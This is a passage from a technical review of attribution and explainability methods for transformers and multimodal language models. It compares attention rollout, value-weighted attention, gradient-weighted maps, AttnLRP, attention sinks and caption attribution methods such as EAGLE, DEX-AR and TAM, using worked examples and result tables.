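Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared attention more directly with what a model uses, in transformers that transcribed or translated speech. For each word, the researchers masked random parts of the sound 20,000 times and recorded how the model's predictions changed. The correlation between the resulting maps and the layer-averaged attention weights was 0.49 to 0.63. It rose to 0.52 to 0.75 when they masked the encoder's output states instead, because the encoder has already mixed information from different moments.

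Papi and colleagues describe this as capturing about half of the relevance of the input, but a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to only a quarter of the variation. They also removed the stretches of sound ranked highest in each map and measured the damage to the transcript. At the same time resolution, attention scored 41.2 and the masking maps 52.9, where a higher score means more damage. But for the smallest model, attention took about 2.5 minutes on the whole test set, compared with 27 hours for the masking maps.

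Attention did better in a different test, but that test does not measure faithfulness. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) took attribution maps from a trained translator and added them to the attention of a new one. With maps from Marian-MT, attention was among the three most helpful of eight attribution methods. With maps from the larger mBART, the attention maps made German-English translation worse under three of the four ways of adding them. The researchers computed their main maps from the human reference translation, so the maps could leak information about the correct answer. This probably explains part of the very large gains, which reached 28.8 BLEU points with the Marian-MT maps.

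### "A" and "kite" in a caption

A captioning model with attention resembles a translator because its weights change with the words it has already written. If it writes "a man flying a kite", a researcher can compare the weights for "kite" with a box drawn around the kite. The second "a" has no such region, but it still depends on the image, since a picture of two kites would need "two". Information about the number of kites may come from many parts of the picture, so changing the weights might leave "a" unchanged, as happened with 65% of the uses of "a" in Moradi and colleagues' translator.

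Xu and colleagues' gate and Lu and colleagues' visual sentinel can both reduce how much the image contributes to a word, much as the end-of-sentence token reduces the source sentence's contribution in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translator. A heatmap that leaves out the gate or sentinel can make "a" look as dependent on the image as "kite".

But "kite" may not depend much on the image either, because "flying a" already suggests it. A researcher can test this by keeping the caption fixed and moving the attention weights away from the kite. If "kite" remains probable, the model may be relying on the preceding words, or information about the kite may have reached it by another route. Removing the kite from the photograph helps separate these explanations. If "kite" is still as probable as before, the support comes from the preceding words or the rest of the scene.

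## Attention across many transformer layers

Each attention head in each layer of a transformer produces its own set of weights for a token. BERT-base, for example, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every token has 144 sets of weights. The simplest way to get one heatmap is to average them, as *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* does for one of its baselines.

An average assumes that each position still stands for the token that started there. In a transformer's self-attention, every position draws on other positions in the same sequence, and a residual connection then adds the result to what the position already held:

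$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The first term carries a position's content forward regardless of the attention weights, so no attention map shows it. The second term mixes in content from other positions. After several layers, the vector at the position of "kite" also contains information from many other tokens, so an attention weight on that position is as hard to interpret as one in the recurrent classifiers of the 2019 dispute.

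Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others. In their examples, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform.

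### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input tokens. It averages the heads in each layer, then averages the resulting matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

Take two tokens and two layers. Each row below belongs to a position that receives information, and each column to a position that supplies it:

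$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging with the identity and multiplying gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.76 & 0.24 \\ 0.44 & 0.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, the second position has a weight of only 0.2 on the first, but by rollout's calculation, 0.44 of the second position's content comes from the first token. Of that, 0.08 arrives through the first position. The other 0.36 was already in the second position, which received it from the first token one layer earlier.

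In the verb model, rollout raised the final layer's correlation with the placeholder test from 0.29 to 0.71. But the first layer's plain weights had already reached 0.69, so rollout was hardly better than the best single layer. On a sentiment classifier, the correlation with gradients was very low for both rollout (0.13) and plain attention in the last layer (0.09). Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow from a position back to each token. It was somewhat more reliable, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

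Rollout gives the residual connection a share of one half in every layer, regardless of the size of the attention output. It weights all heads equally and ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks that transform each position between attention steps. Like plain attention, it is not computed for a particular target score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of what the model's internal vectors contain.

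In models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the sequence. Suppose three tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens available to them. After two layers, rollout attributes 0.32 of the third position's content to the first token and 0.24 to the second, although the third token attended to both equally in each layer.

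### Weights multiplied by value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, worked on the missing value vectors. They multiply each value vector by the head's output matrix, which gives the vector $f(x_j)$ that the head actually adds, and measure the length of the weighted result:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

If a token has a weight of 0.8 but its vector has a length of 0.1, its contribution has a length of 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.6, more than seven times as much.

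Such cases are common in BERT, which gives very large attention weights to commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of a passage. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens generally contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words, so the separator's largest weights tended to fall on its shortest vectors. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but the weights did not reflect this difference.

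They obtained better word alignments from a German-English transformer in the same way. The choice of layer matters. In one example, the decoder had just received "a" and was about to write "student". Earlier layers focused on the German "ein" ("a"), and later ones on "Schüler" ("student"). Averaging over layers would mix evidence about the word already written with evidence for the next one.

The method describes one attention step, so it needs something like rollout to reach the input. It also measures only the length of each vector, but two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that later layers ignore. Like rollout, it does not explain a particular target score.

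### Gradient-weighted maps for images and text

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, added a target score $y$. They multiply every attention weight by its gradient, as *Align before Fuse* does, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_h\big(\max(0,\ \nabla A_h \odot A_h)\big), \qquad \nabla A_h = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h}$$

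Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Suppose a patch has attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in two heads, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. The products are 0.3 and −0.2. The negative product is set to zero and the two heads are averaged, so the patch's score is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. The gradient depends on the value vector, so a patch with a tiny value vector gets a tiny score.

The method then accumulates these matrices from the first layer to the last. For a model with text ($t$) and image ($i$) tokens, it keeps a relevance matrix for each pairing. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices because each token begins with only its own content. $R^{ti}$, which links text positions to image patches, starts at zero. When text tokens attend to one another, the updates are

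$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A} R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A} R^{ti}$$

The second update is needed because a word can pick up image information from another word. When text attends to the image through cross-attention, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top} \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A} R^{it}$$

The bars on $R$ mark a rescaling that balances a token's own content against the content mixed in from other tokens. The factor $\bar{R}^{ii}$ accounts for earlier mixing among the patches. The same rules apply with text and image swapped. A model that puts text and image tokens into one sequence has only self-attention, so it needs only the first rule, with one matrix for all tokens.

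To test the maps, Chefer and colleagues took 10,000 questions about images and removed tokens in order of relevance. LXMERT, a model with cross-attention, kept most of its accuracy when they removed more than 80% of its image tokens, starting with the least relevant. Its accuracy fell steeply when they removed the most relevant first. The new method clearly beat the others on this test. It did about as well as the group's earlier method, which combined gradients with LRP, for text tokens and for VisualBERT, which has only self-attention.

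Chefer and colleagues also turned the maps for DETR, an object detector, into object outlines and compared these with human outlines on COCO. Average precision was 13.1 for their method, 7.2 for their earlier one, 5.6 for plain attention, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout. All the scores are low even though they left out small objects and accepted an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5. The comparison with human outlines also measures plausibility. They tested faithfulness on an image classifier by removing the most relevant patches, and there rollout was not far behind. Accuracy during removal averaged 20.05% for rollout and 17.32% for the new method (lower is better).

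Because the method discards negative products, it cannot show evidence against a word. It also does not show which tokens determined the attention weights.

### Passing relevance through the softmax

LRP covers the whole network, but versions that treat attention weights as constants have the same gap. One is CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues developed for transformers in 2022. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) added rules that also pass relevance to the queries and keys, from which the model computes the weights.

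AttnLRP divides the relevance of an attention output among the products of weight and value in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the weight and half to the value. The half that reaches the weights goes back through the softmax. If score $z_i$ produced weight $s_i$, and $R_i$ is the relevance of that weight, the score receives

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

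In the earlier red umbrella example, two patches had values of 4 and 0 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the output was 3.6. CP-LRP would assign all 3.6 to the first patch's value, while AttnLRP splits it equally between that value and the patch's weight, giving 1.8 to each. Scores of 2.2 and 0 would produce these weights, so the first score receives 2.2 × (1.8 − 0.9 × 1.8) = 0.40 and the second receives nothing. The query and the key then receive 0.20 each. If "red" helped to form the query, AttnLRP can therefore credit it for directing attention to the umbrella.

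The other 1.4 is not passed on. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden constant in the softmax, because the softmax produces equal weights, not zeros, when all the scores are zero. The loss grows as attention becomes more concentrated. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the score would receive only 0.09, so a word that strongly directs attention can get almost no credit for it.

The table shows some of Achtibat and colleagues' results. For the first three columns, they removed tokens from most to least relevant and in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area is better. The last column is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in the text.

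| Method | Vision transformer, labels | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

The next-word column is the closest to captioning. AttnLRP did best there, with Chefer and colleagues' method not far behind, while rollout was much worse than random scores. On the vision transformer, Achtibat and colleagues used a different rule for linear layers to reduce noise. CP-LRP with the same rule scored 6.06, so AttnLRP's lead on that model has little to do with the softmax.

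AttnLRP needs only about one backward pass per target. Researchers have since applied similar relevance propagation rules to multimodal models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them to trace predictions to both image and text tokens.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token is an example of an attention sink, a position that receives large weights but contributes little to the output. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token holds useful information for that head. Putting the weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. The translation model that put its weight on the end-of-sentence token did much the same.

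Language models often use the first token or punctuation as attention sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports an experiment with two small language models, one trained with an extra token in every sample to serve as a sink. That model consistently concentrated its attention on the extra token across layers and heads.

Vision transformers have related positions, but these seem to store information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch vectors in the image model DINOv2 were roughly ten times as long as the rest. They appeared mostly in uniform background and showed up as bright spots in attention maps. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7% of normal vectors but only 22.8% of the long ones. Yet a single long vector was much better for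 identifying what the whole picture showed, with 79.1% accuracy on photographs of aircraft, compared with 17.1% for a normal vector. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model discards what these patches show and reuses them for information about the whole image.

To give the model somewhere else to store it, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input and ignored them at the output. The long vectors disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became smoother. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. A method that finds objects from DINOv2's patch vectors improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset, but with another model, OpenCLIP, it fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the long vectors without retraining the model, by editing the neurons that create them.

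### Sinks in multimodal language models

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found visual attention sinks in models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup", and most of them lay in the background. These patches' internal vectors had extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as does the vector of the language model's start token, a well-known sink. The researchers could therefore use these values to identify sinks without judging by eye whether a patch was relevant.

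They then blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also much shorter than those of other patches, as with BERT's separator. *VisiPruner* (2025) examined where the attention goes when the visual sinks are removed. In one example, they had held 5.3% of the weight in a layer, and the text sinks gained 5.1% after their removal, so very little went to the rest of the image.

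Sinks can still matter to how a model works, because weight on a sink adds little to a head's output but limits how much the head takes from other tokens. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the weight on visual and text sinks to the other image tokens. When they did this only in heads that focused on the image, results improved slightly, and the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. The model could no longer produce usable answers when they did it in every head.

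In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) report that sink tokens formed in the vision encoder, before the image reaches the language model, hold coarse information about the scene and significantly affect the output. This fits Darcet and colleagues' findings. Kang and colleagues identified sinks inside the language model, so they and Luo's group may have studied partly different tokens.

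An attention map for "kite" can have a bright patch in an empty corner of the sky even if the model did not use that piece of sky to recognise the kite. The patch may be a sink that contributes almost nothing, or it may hold a summary of the whole picture, including the kite. If the patch is equally bright for unrelated words, it is probably a sink, and blocking it shows whether it affects the word. Rollout does not solve the problem, because it multiplies the sink's large weights from layer to layer. Methods that include the value vectors give a low score to a sink with a short value vector, but they can still give a high score to a patch that stores a summary.

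Attention sinks also make total image attention a less reliable sign that a word is grounded in the image, because a head can put much of its weight on the image while getting little information from it.

### Recent comparisons

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that rollout is a poor guide to what affects the output, but they disagree on which method is best. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs in 29,000 examples of verb agreement. The table shows how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, treats attention weights as constants and adds up each layer's contribution to the logit.

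| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama but third on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Like Yin and Neubig's grammar test, this benchmark partly measures plausibility. Its scores also depend on correct labels. An earlier version marked the first subject in the sentence even when the verb belonged to a different one. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on another measure from about 0.60 to 0.81.

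*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) questions AttnLRP's rules, partly because the scores they produce depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Removing any one of the numbers changes the result by the same amount in either order.

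They also compared the methods on BERT with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in the output when one word is removed. "Removal" in the table is the gap between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first.

| Method | Leave-one-out correlation, SST | Removal, SST | Leave-one-out correlation, IMDb | Removal, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
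| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, especially in middle and later layers. The SST correlations support this conclusion, but AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the SST removal test. Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard for long reviews. On IMDb, the leave-one-out ranking did less than half as well as either LRP method when words were removed one after another, probably because long reviews repeat the same evidence.

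In other recent tests, the softmax rule made little difference. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures of language models. Altering the tokens that AttnLRP or CP-LRP ranked highest could correct all 60, and altering those that a plain gradient ranked highest could correct 58. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studied transformers that process gene data and found that treating attention weights as constants in one model left the ranking of genes almost unchanged. Its masking scores ranged from 0.9 to 5.1 for LRP and from 0 to 0.9 for rollout.

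Some of these methods cannot be applied to many newer image models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods but could use rollout only on a plain vision transformer. The other designs, which for example restrict attention to small windows or combine it with convolution, lack the single token-to-token matrix that rollout needs. The study also used AttnLRP only on the plain vision transformer, because the available software has no specific rules for the other kinds of attention. *HiLRP* (2026) proposes such rules and tests them on ten architectures. It also reports that faithfulness correlation, a common measure of explanation quality, could not distinguish between the methods on modern vision transformers.

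## Multimodal language models: image evidence or language habit?

Current multimodal language models turn an image into tokens and process them together with the text. A vision encoder converts patches of the image into vectors, and a further layer converts these to the size of the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5, for example, scales images to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 × 14, so each image becomes 576 tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens, the prompt and the answer so far as one sequence, in that order. To generate the next token, it converts the vector at the last position into a logit for every token in its vocabulary.

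In most of these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image tokens come before the question, so the question cannot affect their vectors. The caption cannot affect them either, so they stay the same while the model writes it. Information from the image can reach a new word directly, when the last position attends to image tokens, or indirectly, through prompt and answer tokens that attended to them earlier.

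Captions seem to depend on the image tokens through more layers than short answers do. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that removing all image tokens after an early layer did much more damage to captions and other long outputs than to single-token answers.

When a model captions a photograph "A grey cat sits on top of a suitcase", a researcher may want to know which part of the photograph supported each word, and whether the model needed the photograph at all to produce that word. A heatmap addresses only the first question.

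### Comparing predictions with and without the image

The simplest way to find out whether a word depended on the image is to remove the image, keep the text fixed and compare the predictions. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) measures the difference as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, then divides each token's result by the total for the answer. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) applies a similar measure to mathematics problems with diagrams. Its scores were higher for words that GPT-5 had labelled as impossible to infer without the image.

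*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* argues that comparing a word's probability only without the image and with the whole image can be misleading, because the probability may rise and then fall as more of the image becomes visible. Suppose "suit", the first token of "suitcase", has a probability of 0.30 without the image, 0.90 when only the suitcase is visible and 0.35 with the whole photograph, where a nearby box makes "box" more likely. The first and last probabilities differ by only 0.05, although showing the suitcase alone raises the probability by 0.60.

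### How EAGLE searches for image regions

The same paper introduced EAGLE, which searches for a small set of image regions that keeps chosen words likely and whose removal makes those words unlikely. The words can be a single token, a phrase or the whole caption. EAGLE uses only the model's inputs and the probabilities the model gives to the chosen tokens, so it works without attention weights or gradients.

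EAGLE first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour. Let $V$ be the set of all these regions and $S$ a selection from it. For chosen tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, with the prompt and the preceding text $y_{<i}$ held fixed, the objective is

$$F(S) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid S, y_{<i})}_{\text{insight}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(y_i \mid V \setminus S, y_{<i})\big)}_{\text{necessity}}$$

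The insight score is high if the selected regions alone make the words likely, and the necessity score is high if the words become unlikely when those regions are removed. The region test of Ramanishka and colleagues resembles the insight score for a single region, and ordinary masking resembles the necessity score.

Sixty-four regions have $2^{64}$ subsets, too many to test, so EAGLE uses a greedy search. It tries each region on its own and keeps the one with the highest objective value. It then tries adding each remaining region, keeps the best again, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. The invented figures below are for the word "cat" in a photograph divided into three regions.

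| Regions selected | Probability with only these visible | Probability with these hidden | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.50 | **1.10** |
| Body | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Suitcase | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Head and body | 0.90 | 0.15 | **1.75** |
| Head and suitcase | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.17 |

The search picks the head, then the body, then the suitcase. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations, and each one needs two altered images. A greedy search can also miss the best selection, for example if two regions matter only in combination.

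The way EAGLE colours its heatmap can hide useful regions. In the supplement's algorithm, the first region gets a brightness of 0, and each later region gets the previous region's brightness minus the change in the objective when it is added. Suppose adding the body after the head raises the objective by 0.65, and adding the suitcase raises it by another 0.12, to 1.87. The head, body and suitcase then get 0, −0.65 and −0.77, which become 1, 0.16 and 0 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The body looks almost as unimportant as the suitcase, although it raised the objective much more. The order of the regions is therefore easier to interpret than their colours.

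### Tracking a word as regions appear

To separate image evidence from the language prior, EAGLE reveals the regions in the order it found and records each token's probability at every step. If $\pi_{:r}$ is the set of the first $r$ regions, the influence score of token $i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_{r=1}^{|V|}\Big(p(y_i \mid \pi_{:r}, y_{<i}) - \min_j p(y_i \mid \pi_{:j}, y_{<i})\Big)$$

A flat curve gives a score of zero, which EAGLE interprets as reliance on the language prior. A larger score indicates more reliance on the image. The supplement gives a different formula, which adds up how far the probability lies below its maximum at each step. The two formulas can disagree, as these invented curves show.

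| Token | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Sum above minimum | Sum below maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| suit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give "of" a score of zero, but they rank "cat" and "suit" in opposite orders. The formula in the main text gives higher scores to words that become likely early, while the one in the supplement gives higher scores to words that need many regions.

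Both also start with one region visible. If that region alone raises "cat" to 0.90 and the probability then stays there, the curve is flat and "cat" gets the same score as "of". Including the probability with no regions visible would fix this. The score also ignores the direction of the effect. If a word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as regions appear, its score is positive, even though the image makes the word less likely. Such a word resembles the image-negative tokens in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*. Plotting the whole curve avoids both problems.

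### EAGLE's results and cost

The researchers tested EAGLE on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes (3B and 7B) and InternVL3.5-4B. The models wrote one-sentence factual captions of at most 20 words for COCO photographs and answered questions from the MMVP dataset. The table shows results for single object words in captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Insertion is the word's average probability as image regions appear in order of importance, and deletion is the average as they disappear. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ are gradient-based methods.

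| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Brightest point in object's box | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 21.8% | 24.5 s | 44.3 GB |
| IGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67.3% | 53.1 s | 82.1 GB |
| Token Activation Map | 0.577 | 0.317 | 53.7% | 4.9 s | 18.8 GB |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 77.9% | 435.6 s | 18.0 GB |

EAGLE also did best on whole captions from this model, with an insertion score of 0.701 against 0.561 for the next best method. Its lead was smaller on MMVP questions (0.782 against 0.751), and the researchers attribute this to those answers relying more on reasoning and language priors.

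EAGLE has a built-in advantage on insertion and deletion, because its insight score rewards what insertion measures and its necessity score rewards what deletion measures. With only the insight score, insertion on whole captions stayed almost the same (0.698), but deletion worsened from 0.460 to 0.525. With only the necessity score, deletion barely changed (0.461), but insertion fell to 0.618. The results show that the search finds influential regions and that faster methods miss many of them. The share of brightest points inside the object's box depends less on EAGLE's objective, but it measures plausibility.

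The researchers also used EAGLE to explain known errors in answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. If the model wrongly answered "yes", they searched for the regions that affected the probability of "no". In one image, LLaVA-1.5 mistook a surfboard for a snowboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly covered by a fork, but found the spoon after they removed the head of the fork. Someone must already know that the answer is wrong, so this task differs from detecting hallucinations.

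The model can describe the mask itself. In one of these corrections, Qwen2.5-VL described a truck as "partially obscured by a large black shape that appears to be edited". The answer was right, but it shows that a masked photograph can be unusual input for the model, so some changes in probability may come from the mask rather than the missing evidence.

EAGLE's main practical weakness is that it is slow, taking over seven minutes per caption on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and more than 13 on InternVL3.5-4B. Using 36 regions instead of 64 would cut evaluations from 2,080 to 666, and in the researchers' test the insertion score fell only from 0.701 to 0.687. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) frames the same problem as finding a compact set of regions within an acceptable number of model runs.

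### DEX-AR: gradients in every layer

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, use the model's internals instead of a search, and their method takes about 0.7 seconds per image. It produces a heatmap for each token as follows:

1. In every layer, convert the vector at the last position into a logit for the chosen word, using the model's final output layer.
2. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to the attention weights from the last position in the same layer.
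3. For each attention head, subtract the largest gradient for a text token from the largest for an image token. Set negative results to zero and use the result as the head's weight.
4. Add up the gradients for the image tokens over all heads and layers, using these weights.

A head whose largest image gradient is 0.5 and largest text gradient is 0.2 gets a weight of 0.3. A head with 0.1 for the image and 0.4 for the text gets a weight of zero, so it does not affect the map.

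To make one map for a whole caption, DEX-AR filters the words in a similar way. For each word, it finds the largest image gradient and the largest text gradient across all heads and layers, subtracts the second from the first, and uses the result to weight that word's map. It drops words that are more sensitive to the text than to the image.

Bousselham and colleagues tested the filters on constructed sentences such as "I see a bus as well as a car", where they knew which words named objects. With both filters, the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the scores of object words with those of filler words, rose from 9.2 to 96.1. The word filter alone raised it to 89.3, and the head filter alone to 16.8. But these sentences use a few stock phrases and have no words such as "sits" or "top", which are harder to classify.

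They also hid the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how uncertain the model became about the correct answer. On ImageNet labels with the model BakLLaVA, DEX-AR scored 18.1 and integrated gradients, the next best method, scored 13.5. On open questions with LLaVA-1.5, the eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93, and DEX-AR tied for first. DEX-AR's maps generally covered named objects well, but on the model PaliGemma 20.4% of the maps' total score fell on the objects, compared with 27.0% for Grad-CAM.

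DEX-AR can distinguish repeated words because its gradients change as the model writes. For "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", the map for the first "cat" highlighted the grey cat, and the map for the second highlighted the orange one. The gradients also help discount visual attention sinks, which receive large attention weights but often have little effect on a particular word.

However, the gradient in step 2 measures what would happen if the head attended slightly more to a patch. Chefer and colleagues multiply this gradient by the attention weight, but DEX-AR does not, so a patch that the head barely used can still be bright. DEX-AR also counts any information from a text token as text. If the position of "grey" has already collected information about the cat from the image, a later word can use that evidence by attending to "grey". DEX-AR may then filter out the later word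 as a product of the language prior.

For boats, its maps for all four models highlighted the sky and water, and for a train, its map for LLaVA focused on the tracks. Bousselham and colleagues list these as failures but suggest that the models may have learned to rely on the surroundings. If so, the maps are faithful. Hiding the tracks and the train separately would test whether LLaVA relies on the tracks.

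### Token Activation Map: subtracting the maps of earlier words

Token Activation Map, or TAM, starts from the vectors of the image tokens. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* applies the model's final output layer to each of these vectors, as if the model were about to write a word at that position. If $f_j$ is the final vector of image token $j$ and $w_{\text{cat}}$ is the output layer's weight vector for "cat", the raw map is

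$$A_j = \max(0,\ f_j \cdot w_{\text{cat}})$$

Raw maps for related words often look alike. In one example, the map for "fork" also covered a plate, which the model had mentioned earlier. TAM therefore averages the maps for words in the prompt and earlier in the answer, giving more weight to words related to the current one. It scales this average to match the current word's map as closely as possible, then subtracts it from that map.

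Suppose the map for "fork" has values of 4, 3 and 1 on the fork, the plate and the table, and the average map has 0, 2 and 1. The best scale is

$$s = \frac{4 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1}{0^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} = 1.4$$

Subtracting 1.4 times the average leaves 4, 0.2 and −0.4, and TAM sets the negative value to zero. A filter then smooths isolated bright spots by sorting the values in each 3 × 3 window and giving the most weight to those nearest the median.

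The text comes after the image tokens and cannot change their vectors, so the raw map for "fork" would cover the plate even if the model had never written "plate". The TAM paper describes this activation as interference from earlier words, but a more likely explanation is that an image token showing a plate supports several words that often occur together. Subtraction can still make the map clearer, but it does not undo an effect of the earlier text.

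This also explains why the raw map for a repeated word is the same each time, as Bousselham and colleagues point out. If the picture shows two cats, only the subtraction and filtering can make the map for the second "cat" differ from the map for the first. In their test on ImageNet with LLaVA-1.5, hiding the highest-ranked pixels gave a score of 1.82 for TAM and 2.31 for DEX-AR.

### Adding image scales and changing the subtraction

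*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ERCR, a method that starts from the same raw maps. ERCR processes the picture at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and averages the three maps, because a patch boundary that splits an object at one size may fall elsewhere at another.

They also subtract a fitted average of earlier maps, but choose its weights differently. For each earlier position, ERCR compares the model's 50 most likely next tokens with those at the current position. The less the two lists overlap, the more weight the earlier map gets. TAM does nearly the opposite, giving more weight to related words. Liang and colleagues reason that a related word's map may contain real evidence for the current word, which subtraction would remove.

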